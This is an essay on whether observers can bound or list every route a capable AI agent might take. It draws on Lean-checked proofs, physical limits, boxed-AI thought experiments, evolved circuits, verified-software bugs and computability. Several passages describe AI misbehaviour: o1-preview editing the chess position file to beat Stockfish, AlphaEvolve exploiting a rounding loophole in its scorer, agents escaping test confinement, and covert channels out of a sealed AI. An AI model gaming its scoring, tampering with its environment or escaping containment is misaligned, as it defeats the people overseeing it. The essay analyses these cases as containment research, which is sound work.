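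Lean cannot check whether a proof is new. Mathematicians have to search the literature for that, and AI solutions to other Erdős problems have often turned out to be less original than they looked. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 397, which had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallied the entries on a community wiki that tracks such work, using data up to June 2026. By the lower of its two counts, AI systems had made 81 contributions with little human involvement and no comparable earlier work known at the time. People later found such work for 24 of them.

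Even a new proof may be unremarkable. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls that problem the first that an AI system solved on its own with no earlier solution in the literature, but Liu describes it as minor and within reach of known methods. Successes are also rare. Liu reports that Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, solved four open problems by itself in a study of 700. That rate is reassuring about any particular problem, but it offers little reassurance to someone trying to list every route, since one missed route makes the list incomplete.

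Errors are another reason to discount surprising AI results that nobody has checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, about half of them unverified. According to Liu, within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

The largest claim came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released a formal proof of about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper, which would run to more than 250,000 pages. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes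 how they ran it through several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using several helps because programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

Nobody understands the whole argument yet. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, but don't explain how the proof works. This situation is new. Mathematicians can be confident that the proof works although none of them can follow all of it, because they know the rules and a machine can apply them across 17 million lines.

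This confidence covers only the question that was checked. In September OpenAI published a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Liu reports that critics disputed whether its formal statement matched the informal claim. A person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the intended claim.

### Absolute bounds

Experts sometimes believe in a limit that does not exist. Erdős studied how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than $n$ such pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, he conjectured that the number of pairs is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where the exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified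 the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, and noted that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture.

The grid comes from one of the simplest number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. The model used an infinite series of increasingly complicated number fields. Mathematicians had built such series decades ago for other purposes, and some had considered using number fields on this problem. The improvement is tiny but enough to disprove the conjecture. In the version by Alon and colleagues, the exponent is about $1 + 6 \times 10^{-38}$, so the number of points, $n$, would need more than $10^{36}$ digits before the count was guaranteed to reach even $2n$.

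A proved limit on the same quantity still holds. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter showed in the 1980s that the number of pairs is at most a constant times $n^{4/3}$, so no agent can find an arrangement of points that exceeds it. The OpenAI model's new result lies between what people had already constructed and this limit, the only range in which an improvement was possible.

Known rules sometimes let an observer prove something about every possible route to a goal, including those nobody has thought of, without supplying a list of them. Yudkowsky's example from chemistry is that no agent, however intelligent, can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. A lead atom has 82 protons and a gold atom has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the nucleus. This also holds for reagents that chemists have yet to synthesise, because the argument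 depends only on what all chemical reactions have in common.

He specifies non-radioactive chemical reagents, which matters because a physicist with a particle accelerator can knock three protons out of a lead nucleus. The bound rules out reaching the result by certain means, so it protects an observer only if the agent has no other means.

Physics provides many bounds like this one. An engine that takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and releases waste heat at $T_c$, both measured from absolute zero, can convert at most

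$$1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

of the heat into work. With a boiler at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300, that is half. Someone who couldn't improve an engine in any way can still say that a superintelligent engineer will not get 51 per cent from those temperatures. On the other hand, the formula doesn't help at all in guessing what the engineer would use the power for.

### Bounding effects instead of listing options

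Bounded AI, a proposal from early 2025, applies the same idea to the design of AI systems. Developers would choose a domain for a system and justify limits on its effects, instead of trying to anticipate its choices. They would have to say how large the effects could become inside and outside the domain, and whether people could notice and interrupt them in time in each case. The limits should be tighter outside the domain, where developers have less control. If the possible effects are large or uncertain, people need stronger assurance that they can interrupt them. A system counts as bounded if these statements are enough to infer that using it will not cause unacceptable damage.

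The proposal's example of an existing system that qualifies is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The proposal still depends on knowing the rules. Its proponents say that developers must understand a domain well enough to establish the limits, and that this excludes risky areas where understanding is poor, such as automating AI alignment research.

The people who checked the Riemann proof did something similar on a small scale. Lean source files can run instructions on the computer that opens them, so a malicious file could do damage without containing a mathematical error. The checkers converted the proof into a format that could not run anything. In that format the code could only pass or fail, so they did not have to work out what its 17 million lines might do.

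Critics doubt that developers can build a system that reasons very well in one domain and poorly in others. Proponents argued that this is possible, and pointed out that OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level science questions but could not play perfect tic-tac-toe. That was reasonable evidence in early 2025, but it is weaker now. GPT-5.4 Pro is a general-purpose model available to anyone with the right subscription, and OpenAI did not build it specially for number theory. A limit that relies on a general model being bad at something may last only until the next model. Restricting what the system can affect, as the inert format did, avoids that problem.

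### When nobody knows the rules

Someone from the tenth century who was asked how to cool a house would have sensible ideas, such as building it somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but would not suggest an air conditioner. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, lets the gas lose heat outdoors, and then lets it expand, which makes it colder than the room. As with Yudkowsky's 11th-century sketch, even an exact blueprint would not help this person understand the machine, because they don't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

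The air conditioner is like the Riemann proof in that the observer can't follow how it works. Mathematicians had a checker for the proof, but a tenth-century householder could check the air conditioner only by building it and switching it on, which would be a bad way to test a dangerous plan.

Yudkowsky thinks human minds are a domain of this kind. On the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he lists optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and afterimages from bright lights as signs of how poorly we understand our own brains. He concludes that people facing a superintelligence in such a domain should expect to lose to a strategy they would not understand even after seeing it.

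The examples show that people react to some inputs in ways they would not have guessed. They are weaker evidence that some input could steer a person towards a goal of the agent's choosing. An afterimage fades within seconds, and as far as anyone knows, a stranger cannot trigger mania with a sentence. But no theory of the mind lets psychologists prove a limit on persuasion, as engineers can prove a limit on the efficiency of engines, so how far a stronger agent could go remains an open question.

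Yudkowsky writes on the same MIRI page that people cannot mentally check all the possibilities a smarter AI examines, and that they cannot inspect its output to determine whether the consequences will be good. The first claim holds even when the rules are fully known, as problem 1196 shows. The second depends on the domain. In mathematics, people can check a proof they could never have found, if they care only about whether the theorem is true. They cannot check a business plan or a drug this way, because its consequences depend on a world they know only in part.

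Some forecasters reply that this makes the world sound more mysterious than it is. A superintelligence would face the same laws of physics as we do and probably won't overturn well-tested ones, so its inventions may look familiar. They cite AlphaZero, which rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and won its matches against Stockfish. Experts could make sense of most of its moves, and it still lost 24 of 1,200 games. Human players learned modest lessons from it, such as pushing the pawn on the edge of the board a little more often. Similarly, an AI asked to run a paperclip factory would presumably recommend good equipment, economies of scale and a site near cheap energy. These forecasters conclude that in fields we understand well, a stronger agent mostly does what we already do, only better.

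Others answered that the best Go programs overturned more of what experts believed than chess programs did. They added that tic-tac-toe programs have no surprises for us, chess programs have a few and Go programs have more, so the trend suggests that richer domains would bring even more surprises.

Problem 1196 supports both sides. Every ingredient of the proof was in the textbooks, as the forecasters would expect, yet specialists had overlooked the combination for about ninety years. Familiar ingredients should make a proposed plan easier to review, but people trying to list plans in advance may still miss some combinations.

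### Small worlds and undiscovered actions

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described an ideal decision-maker who lists every state the world might be in and every available act, and knows what each act would lead to in each state. Savage thought this was reasonable only for simplified problems, which he called small worlds, and remarked that nobody could plan a picnic or even play chess that way. Later writers use "large world" for situations in which such a list is out of reach. Chess has completely known rules, so by Savage's example a person can know all the rules of a domain and still face a large world.

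His decision-maker at least knows which acts are available. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) drops that assumption. It adapts the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, and each action determines the chances of reaching each possible next state and the reward for getting there. In the adapted version, the agent knows about only some of its actions, but it has a special "explore" action that may reveal a new one. The paper's examples include a mathematician looking for a proof technique and someone looking for the power button on a new phone.

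Whether the agent ends up playing well depends on how its chance of making a discovery changes as it keeps failing. If it is looking for a power button, the chance rises with each failure because fewer places are left to press. The chance stays constant if the agent tests possible actions at random. In the search for a proof, Halpern and colleagues expect the chance to fall, because a searcher who keeps failing comes to suspect that no proof exists.

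Suppose that exactly one action is missing and that the chance of finding it on attempt $k$ is $1/(k+1)^2$. The probability of still not having found it after $t$ attempts is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}.$$

The probability of failure is 75 per cent after one attempt, about 55 per cent after ten and 50.05 per cent after a thousand. It never drops below one half, so an agent that searches forever still has an even chance of missing the action, even if it knows that the action exists and what the reward would be. If the chance of trying the action on attempt $k$ instead falls more slowly, as $1/(k+1)$, the probability of failure after $t$ attempts is $1/(t+1)$, or 1 per cent after 99 attempts.

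Halpern and colleagues proved that the result depends on the sum of the chances of success over all attempts. If the sum is finite and no attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee that the agent will learn to play nearly as well as possible. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm eventually learns to do so, at a speed that depends on how quickly the sum grows. A constant chance is enough to learn in a reasonable time, so they expect that a computer can learn to fly a helicopter by trying combinations of its controls.

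The specialists on problem 1196 were in something like the first situation, where everyone starts with the same moves. The hundredth attempt is then not much more likely to succeed than the tenth, and the chances may shrink too fast for persistence to make up for it. GPT-5.4 Pro started with different moves, so it did not need to be a better mathematician than Lichtman or Tao, and nothing in the paper suggests that it was.

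In this model, a long search that finds nothing can also leave substantial doubt about whether an option is missing. A safety team might think it equally likely that its list of an AI system's options is complete or that one option is missing, then search a thousand times and find nothing. If the chance of finding a missing option on the $k$th search is $1/(k+1)$, the probability that one is missing falls to about 0.1 per cent. If the chance is $1/(k+1)^2$, that probability is still about one in three. Halpern and colleagues' algorithm takes these chances as an input, but a safety team would have to guess them.

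## What changes when actions reach causes the model leaves out?

The third proposed criterion classes a domain as rich if an agent's actions can reach causes outside the observer's model, even if the board is tiny and everyone knows the rules. In chess, for example, the rules determine what counts as a move, but a player can also act in the physical world in ways the rules don't treat as moves, such as bribing the referee.

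A physical system works on several levels at once, called causal layers. A chess program's logic runs on hardware, which runs on electrical currents, and people look at the screen. A proof about the game covers only the program logic.

### Winning a real chess game

Yudkowsky listed ways to win a chess game in real life. A player could choose a move likely to fool this particular opponent, annoy them, bribe them with candy or a promise to lose future games, drug them, shoot them, switch the pieces while they look away, pay the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. A chess program could use the radio trick from his tic-tac-toe example to build a smarter agent on the Internet. The last item is any other way to get what the player wanted from winning.

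None of this is possible in logical chess, which is why Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, calls real-world chess rich and logical chess not rich.

Yudkowsky claims that almost all real-world problems belong to rich domains, or may do so as far as anyone knows, because most things in the world interact with many others. His chess list supports this less than it seems to. Tournament organisers already forbid bribery and piece-switching, so a sensible person could have named most of the items. The better evidence is that he couldn't finish the list and had to end it with a catch-all.

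"Almost all" and "may" are vague, so he restates the claim as a rule that people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are as limited as those of a certain theorem-proving machine. He doesn't derive the one-third figure, and it is better read as a minimum level of doubt than as an estimate.

The rule still requires strong evidence. To get the chance that a system is uncontainable down to 1 per cent, a developer has to lower the odds from 1:2 to 1:99. That takes evidence about fifty times more likely if the system is containable than if it isn't. A year without surprises is unlikely to be that strong, because an uncontainable system might also go a year without any.

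### The theorem-proving exception

The theorem-proving machine comes from an imaginary argument between Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and to be safe she puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. Bob replies that other radio waves, which depend on currents in the AI's transistors, will also leave the chamber. Alice adds three nested simulations and tells the AI nothing about its hardware or about people. Bob says it could learn a lot by examining its own code.

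Alice then cuts the AI's answers to a few bits, and Bob points out that the AI can still choose when to answer. If the AI can send a one-bit answer at any second within an hour, it has 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 distinguishable messages, or almost 13 bits. Alice therefore has to fix the time of the answer as well.

Her final design is the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose the theorems in advance. The AI sends a proof to a simple checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then thermite destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work. Even if the AI is incomprehensibly clever, people outside receive only a 0 or a 1, and they can decide beforehand how to respond to each.

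Bob's last objection is that the oracle is now useless for protecting the world from other AIs, because the hard part of that research is deciding which theorems are worth proving. If the AI could suggest theorems, it would again have a wide channel to people. Many mathematicians would still love an oracle, but they would also want to read its proofs, and a proof like that of the Riemann hypothesis contains far more than one bit of information.

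### Agents inside the world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019) why standard theory makes the other layers easy to overlook. They describe Alexei, who plays a video game, and Emmy, who is "playing" real life. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, so he is uncertain only about which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game.

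Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which agents like her differ from Alexei:

- They have no well-defined input and output channels.
- They are smaller than their environment, so they cannot store a detailed and accurate model of it.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- They are made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

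Most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which interacts with its environment only by sending actions and receiving observations and rewards. Someone who equates an AI system's options with its output channels also treats it like Alexei, though a real system runs on a physical computer that draws power, gives off heat and sits in a building with people in it.

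Like Emmy, the person writing the list has a model of the world that must fit inside their head or a computer smaller than the world, so it must leave something out. If a domain counted as rich whenever the observer's model left out a cause, every physical domain would be rich and the criterion could not distinguish between them. But Emmy's size also limits what she can do. She can't predict most of the distant effects of her actions, and it is hard to base a plan on an effect she can neither predict nor detect.

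### Circuits that used the rest of the laboratory

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex used a search procedure to design electronic circuits and tested each design on real hardware. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. A designer would normally use a clock to time the signal, but Thompson's circuit had no clock. It could use only 100 logic cells in the corner of a chip, and each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the signals. He writes that many people thought it couldn't be done.

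A string of 1,800 bits set the wiring, which allows about $10^{542}$ designs. Thompson began with 50 random strings and ran a genetic algorithm for 5,000 generations. In each generation, the algorithm scored every string on the chip for five seconds, favoured the higher scorers as parents, mixed pairs of them and changed a few bits at random. The 250,000 tests took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit made no visible mistakes.

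Thompson then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and found that only 32 mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when their outputs were fixed. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The cells were built to act as logic gates, but the search didn't take that into account and kept any electrical behaviour that raised the score.

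In the 1997 paper, Thompson moved the design only to a different corner of the same chip, although retellings often say it would not work on any other chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent in the new corner, but another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit worked over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but it began to make errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

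*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a later experiment that used a reconfigurable circuit board with ten transistors. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator with no capacitors. An oscillator is a circuit that produces its own steady signal. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, but some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Layzell had rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started, because ten transistors almost never start oscillating by chance. These other circuits seem to have amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and the signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of each test to earn a good score. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

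Other circuits relied on the equipment around them. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current leaked to ground through it. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

When Layzell's team simulated the successful oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected to find, the simulated circuits did not oscillate, so the model was still missing something that mattered. But one of the circuits that needed the oscilloscope worked in simulation once a resistor replaced the oscilloscope. Bird and Layzell conclude that a simulation, unlike a real laboratory, limits what a search can discover, because the experimenter has to specify every way the environment can affect the circuit.

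The evolved radio, often cited in support of Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe program that turns its transistors into a transmitter, only received signals, and the search that produced it could rewire the board directly. An ordinary program cannot rewire its processor. It can alter the faint signals the processor gives off by changing which instructions run, but a person or device has to be receiving them.

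### Proofs about software

Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, and then test whether it fails anyway. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes one such test of compilers, which translate code that people can read into instructions for a machine. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the rest had probably made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong instructions.

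One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved by machine that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found wrong answers here too, including one in a simple comparison of −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1. This bug and five like it were in the part of the compiler that the proof did not cover. Two more came from CompCert's model of the processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in one kind of instruction. CompCert produced −44,432, which is below the 16-bit minimum of −32,768, and the next program in the chain caught the error.

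CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the compiler, partly because of these reports. Yang and colleagues then tested the early-2011 version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong instructions. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, at least for programs like those Csmith generates, which contain no text strings or decimal numbers.

The same pattern shows up in networked software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of data consistent on several servers, each with a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs:

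| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server mistook part of a client's data for a new command |
| Tools that check the proofs | 3 | The tool accepted incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | The proof still passed after the researchers disabled a safeguard against repeated requests |
| Logic for keeping the copies consistent | 0 | |

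The last row is impressive because this logic is notoriously difficult and the researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in it. Almost all the failures were in a few hundred lines that connected the proved program to everything else. In one of the 11 cases, the crash happened inside code generated from the proved program. The proof had assumed unlimited memory, but when a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind asked for the missing entries, the function that assembled them ran out of stack memory.

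Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising from three research prototypes, and they cannot count the bugs they missed. Still, anyone trying to break a verified system would do better to start with the parts its proof doesn't cover.

Cryptography has a cleaner example. In a one-time pad, the sender combines each bit $m$ of a message with a random key bit $k$ by adding them without carrying, which gives the ciphertext bit $c = m \oplus k$. The message 1011 and the key 0110 give 1101. But every other four-bit message also gives 1101 under exactly one key, and all 16 keys are equally likely. For a message of $n$ bits,

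$$P(c \mid m) = 2^{-n} \ \text{ for every } m, \quad \text{so} \quad P(m \mid c) = P(m).$$

Claude Shannon published a proof in 1949 that an eavesdropper who reads the ciphertext learns nothing about which message the sender chose, even with unlimited computing power.

The proof assumes that nobody uses a key twice. If two messages share a key, adding their ciphertexts cancels it:

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (m_1 \oplus k) \oplus (m_2 \oplus k) = m_1 \oplus m_2.$$

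In 1942 the Soviet Union printed tens of thousands of pages of one-time pad key twice, which let American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 secret Soviet messages. Their method doesn't work on a pad that is used correctly.

Even when a cipher is used correctly, the equipment can reveal the message. During the Second World War, the US military enciphered teleprinter messages with a Bell Telephone machine that added a tape of key to the text. According to *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, a declassified history by the US National Security Agency, a Bell engineer noticed that an oscilloscope across the laboratory jumped whenever the machine advanced. To convince the Army of the risk, engineers recorded signals for an hour from a building about 80 feet from one of its code rooms, and a few hours later produced about 75 per cent of the text. Shannon's theorem covers the ciphertext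 but not the electrical signals a machine gives off while producing it.

### AI systems that left the intended game

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against the chess engine Stockfish. They gave each model a command shell, which let it play moves but also read and change files. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by tampering in about 37 per cent of its games and succeeded in about 6 per cent. When it succeeded, it had typically edited the file that stored the position so that Stockfish was hopelessly behind. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried tampering only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work.

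Someone who modelled the task as a computer with a shell would have found this route quickly, while someone who modelled it as chess would not have listed it. Palisade set up the experiment with this kind of strategy in mind. The models used an unprotected file one layer below the board and didn't need any hidden physics.

Loopholes can also appear where a program only outputs numbers. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has language models rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) tests it on 67 mathematical problems. One was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from at least four other corners. The first scoring program counted distances as equal if they differed by only a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of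 the corners in almost the same place.

This works because of a basic fact about distances. For any corner $P$ and any two others $Q_1$ and $Q_2$,

$$\big|\,|PQ_1| - |PQ_2|\,\big| \le |Q_1Q_2|.$$

If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are closer together than the permitted error, the scoring program counts them as equally far from every point. The mathematicians meant exact distances, but the program used rounded ones. Exact arithmetic closes this loophole, as does tracking the largest possible rounding error and assuming the worst case. AlphaEvolve and the evolved radio both exploited a difference between what people wanted and what they measured, although AlphaEvolve's output never had to work outside the computer.

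In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents they had meant to confine during security tests had reached the real systems of outside organisations.

### Contact is not enough

Yudkowsky's own example of entanglement shows why the criterion needs tightening. A pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon. Lifting a 100-gram pebble by 10 metres towards the Moon changes the Moon's acceleration by about

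$$\frac{2Gm\,\Delta r}{r^3} \approx 2 \times 10^{-36}\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $m$ is the pebble's mass, $\Delta r$ is the 10 metres and $r$ is the distance to the Moon. If you hold it there for two seconds, the Moon moves by about $5 \times 10^{-36}$ metres. A proton is more than $10^{20}$ times wider than that, and the calculation ignores the Earth's recoil, which cancels most of the effect. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI probably couldn't use the pull, because it couldn't isolate any part of the effect that it could control.

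An effect may be useless because it is small, but also because nobody can predict it or trace it to its cause. Weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that waving your arm today may well change whether it rains somewhere next month. You still can't use this to prevent rain on a chosen day, because nobody can work out which wave would do it, and by the time the rain arrives you can't tell whether your arm affected it.

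A layer therefore gives an agent new routes only if the agent can affect the layer or change how the layer affects it, can predict or observe the effect, and can use the effect to get closer to some result.

| Case | Affect? | Predict or observe? | Use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the Moon with a pebble | Barely | No | No |
| Changing next month's weather by waving an arm | Probably | No | No |
| Evolved circuits picking up radio signals | Yes, through the wiring | Yes, through the score | Yes |
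| Chess models with a shell | Yes, by editing a file | Yes, by reading it back | Yes |
| Alice's sealed AI and its stray radio waves | Yes | Alice thinks not | Unknown |

In Bird and Layzell's experiment, many of the circuits that failed to oscillate had an output voltage that rose when a hand came near. The third condition explains why the search never developed this sensitivity. Circuits were not scored on detecting people, and a different score might have produced a proximity sensor.

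The conditions also help to sort the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, and show that the same software is richer for an agent that can reach more of its surroundings. Of the 11 bugs in the connecting code, the researchers list client input as the trigger for only two, so an attacker who could only send requests could have triggered at least those two. An attacker who also controlled how the network delivered messages could have triggered another three, by splitting, duplicating or dropping them. The others needed a server to crash or fall behind, or an error in the operating system.

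The second condition is the hardest to judge. The evolutionary search worked without any knowledge of radio because it had feedback from thousands of tests. Running a system only once and showing it no results would remove that feedback and stop a blind search. It might not stop an agent that could predict the effect from physics, since that agent would need only one attempt. An observer therefore has to judge what a stronger agent could predict before calling a layer unusable, which brings back part of the original problem.

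### When can an observer rule out a layer?

The laws of physics can sometimes determine what is possible, as they do for the efficiency of engines. For example, light takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so a program that runs for one second cannot observe any effect it has there.

Noise gives a more useful limit. Suppose a computer in a sealed room gives off a faint signal, and random noise covers most of it. Shannon showed that the number of bits per second that anyone can send reliably through such a channel is at most

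$$C = B \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right),$$

where $B$ is the range of frequencies available, $S$ is the power of the signal and $N$ is the power of the noise. With a range of 1 MHz and a signal a trillion times weaker than the noise, this is about $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ bits per second. That comes to about 0.005 bits in an hour, or 45 bits in a year. The limit applies to every possible code, so an engineer who has measured the signal and the noise correctly can rule out this layer for a short run and perhaps not for a long one.

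Designers can also make a layer irrelevant. Digital engineers usually synchronize the parts of a circuit to a clock, so that a slightly slow or warm transistor doesn't change the result. Thompson deliberately dropped this restriction, and his circuit became sensitive to an open window. The restriction protects against a stronger agent only if the agent can't remove it.

Each of these arguments starts by naming a layer, but a safety case can fail because of a layer that nobody named. In *Rich domain*, Yudkowsky advises designers to flag every point at which they assume that an agent's options are narrow. He warns that a system that is safe only because of such an assumption fails the Omni Test, which requires a system to remain safe even if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful. Few useful systems would pass. A bridge would fail a similar test, since engineers design it for a maximum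 load, although traffic doesn't search for weak points as an agent may.

Testing can reveal some of the layers a model leaves out. Fonseca and colleagues suggest breaking a program on purpose and running the proof again. If the proof still passes, the specification is incomplete. They also built tests for the places where the proved code meets the rest of the system, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs but miss the stack overflow. Because they designed the tests after finding the bugs, that rate is weak evidence of how many new bugs the tests would catch. They say a proof would ideally also establish a limit on a program's memory use, but they did not know how to do that for a distributed system.

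## Does combining actions without limit make the options unlistable?

The evolved circuits surprised their designers by using causes outside the model. An agent can also find unlisted routes using only well-known actions if it can compose them, that is, use the result of one as an ingredient of the next. Under the fourth proposed criterion, a domain is rich if nothing limits this composition.

Suppose an AI system has 20 tools, such as a file editor and a web browser, and uses ten of them in a row. Each step has 20 options, so the number of possible sequences is

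$$20^{10} \approx 1.02 \times 10^{13}.$$

A person checking one sequence per second would need more than 320,000 years, and that figure counts only the choice of tool. If every step also includes a typed instruction of 100 characters from an alphabet of 30, ten steps allow about $10^{1490}$ sequences.

### A long list and no list

The list of possible sequences of the 20 tools is long, but a short program can print it, and an observer can sometimes reason about every sequence at once. A state is safe if no private file has left the computer. If every tool used in a safe state leads only to another safe state, then no sequence that starts in a safe state can reach an unsafe one, however long it is. A bishop in chess never leaves its colour for the same reason.

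The words "in any safe state" matter because one tool can change what another does. Suppose one tool emails a weekly report to the people in an address book, and another edits any file. An observer who tests each tool separately will probably find both harmless. But an agent with both tools can send any file to anyone by pasting it into the report and adding the recipient to the address book.

Sequences of any finite length can be listed in order, although the list never ends. With two tools, A and B, it runs A, B, AA, AB, BA, BB, AAA and so on, and every sequence eventually appears. But unlimited composition can make it impossible to work out, in general, what the sequences do.

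### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can determine in every case whether a program will finish or run forever. Suppose someone had a checker that could do this for any program and any input. They could then write a new program, Contrary, which reads the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would finish if it read its own text. Contrary runs forever if the checker's result is "finishes" and stops if the result is "runs forever".

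When Contrary reads its own text, it does the opposite of whatever result the checker gives, so a checker that is always right cannot exist. The proof assumes only that a computer could run the checker, so it also applies to a superintelligent program.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this to practically any question about what programs do. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program will ever email a stranger. Given any program P, one can write another that runs P inside a simulation without email and, if P finishes, emails a stranger. Knowing whether the new program sends the email would reveal whether P finishes, so a checker that always knew would solve the halting problem. The same argument works for any behaviour that some programs show and others don't, but not for questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

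An agent that can run any program it writes, like the chess-playing models that Palisade gave a command shell, can combine actions without limit in this sense. No general method can decide which results such an agent could reach.

An observer with unlimited time could still list the reachable results. They could run the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, writing down each result as it appears. Every reachable result would eventually be listed. But if a result hasn't appeared yet, the observer can't tell whether it will appear later or never, so no method can certify that the list is complete.

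Real computers have finite memory, which in principle limits how far the theorem applies to them. A program running in $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Running the program until one of these happens would show whether it stops. But even 300 bits allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so this method can be impractical.

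Turing's theorem also limits the agent, which can't always predict what its own programs will do. But this hinders the agent less than the observer, because the agent can try programs until it finds one that works, while the observer has to rule out all of them.

### A card game that can run any program

Actions can be combined without limit even in a game. In the trading card game *Magic: The Gathering*, two players fight with creatures and spells, using decks they build from more than 20,000 cards. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) proved in *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* that no general method can determine who will win, even when neither player has any choices left.

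Churchill and colleagues built a Turing machine inside the game. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. Theirs has two states and 18 symbols and is universal, which means it can run any program written on its tape.

In their version, the tape is a row of creatures. A creature's type stands for a symbol, and its toughness shows its distance from the head, starting at 2 for the creature under the head. At the start of each step, a player has to cast a spell that takes 2 from every creature's toughness, which kills only the creature under the head. Its death triggers another card with a rule such as "whenever an Aetherborn dies, create a white Sliver", which writes the new symbol. The new creature's colour determines which side of the tape gets tougher and which gets weaker, and this moves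 the head.

The first player wins if the program finishes. Otherwise the game goes on forever, which the rules count as a draw, so anyone who could always predict the outcome could solve the halting problem. In an earlier four-player version, some card effects were optional, and a player could break the machine by declining one. The 2019 version uses only compulsory effects, and a legal 60-card tournament deck can set it up on the first turn with the right draw.

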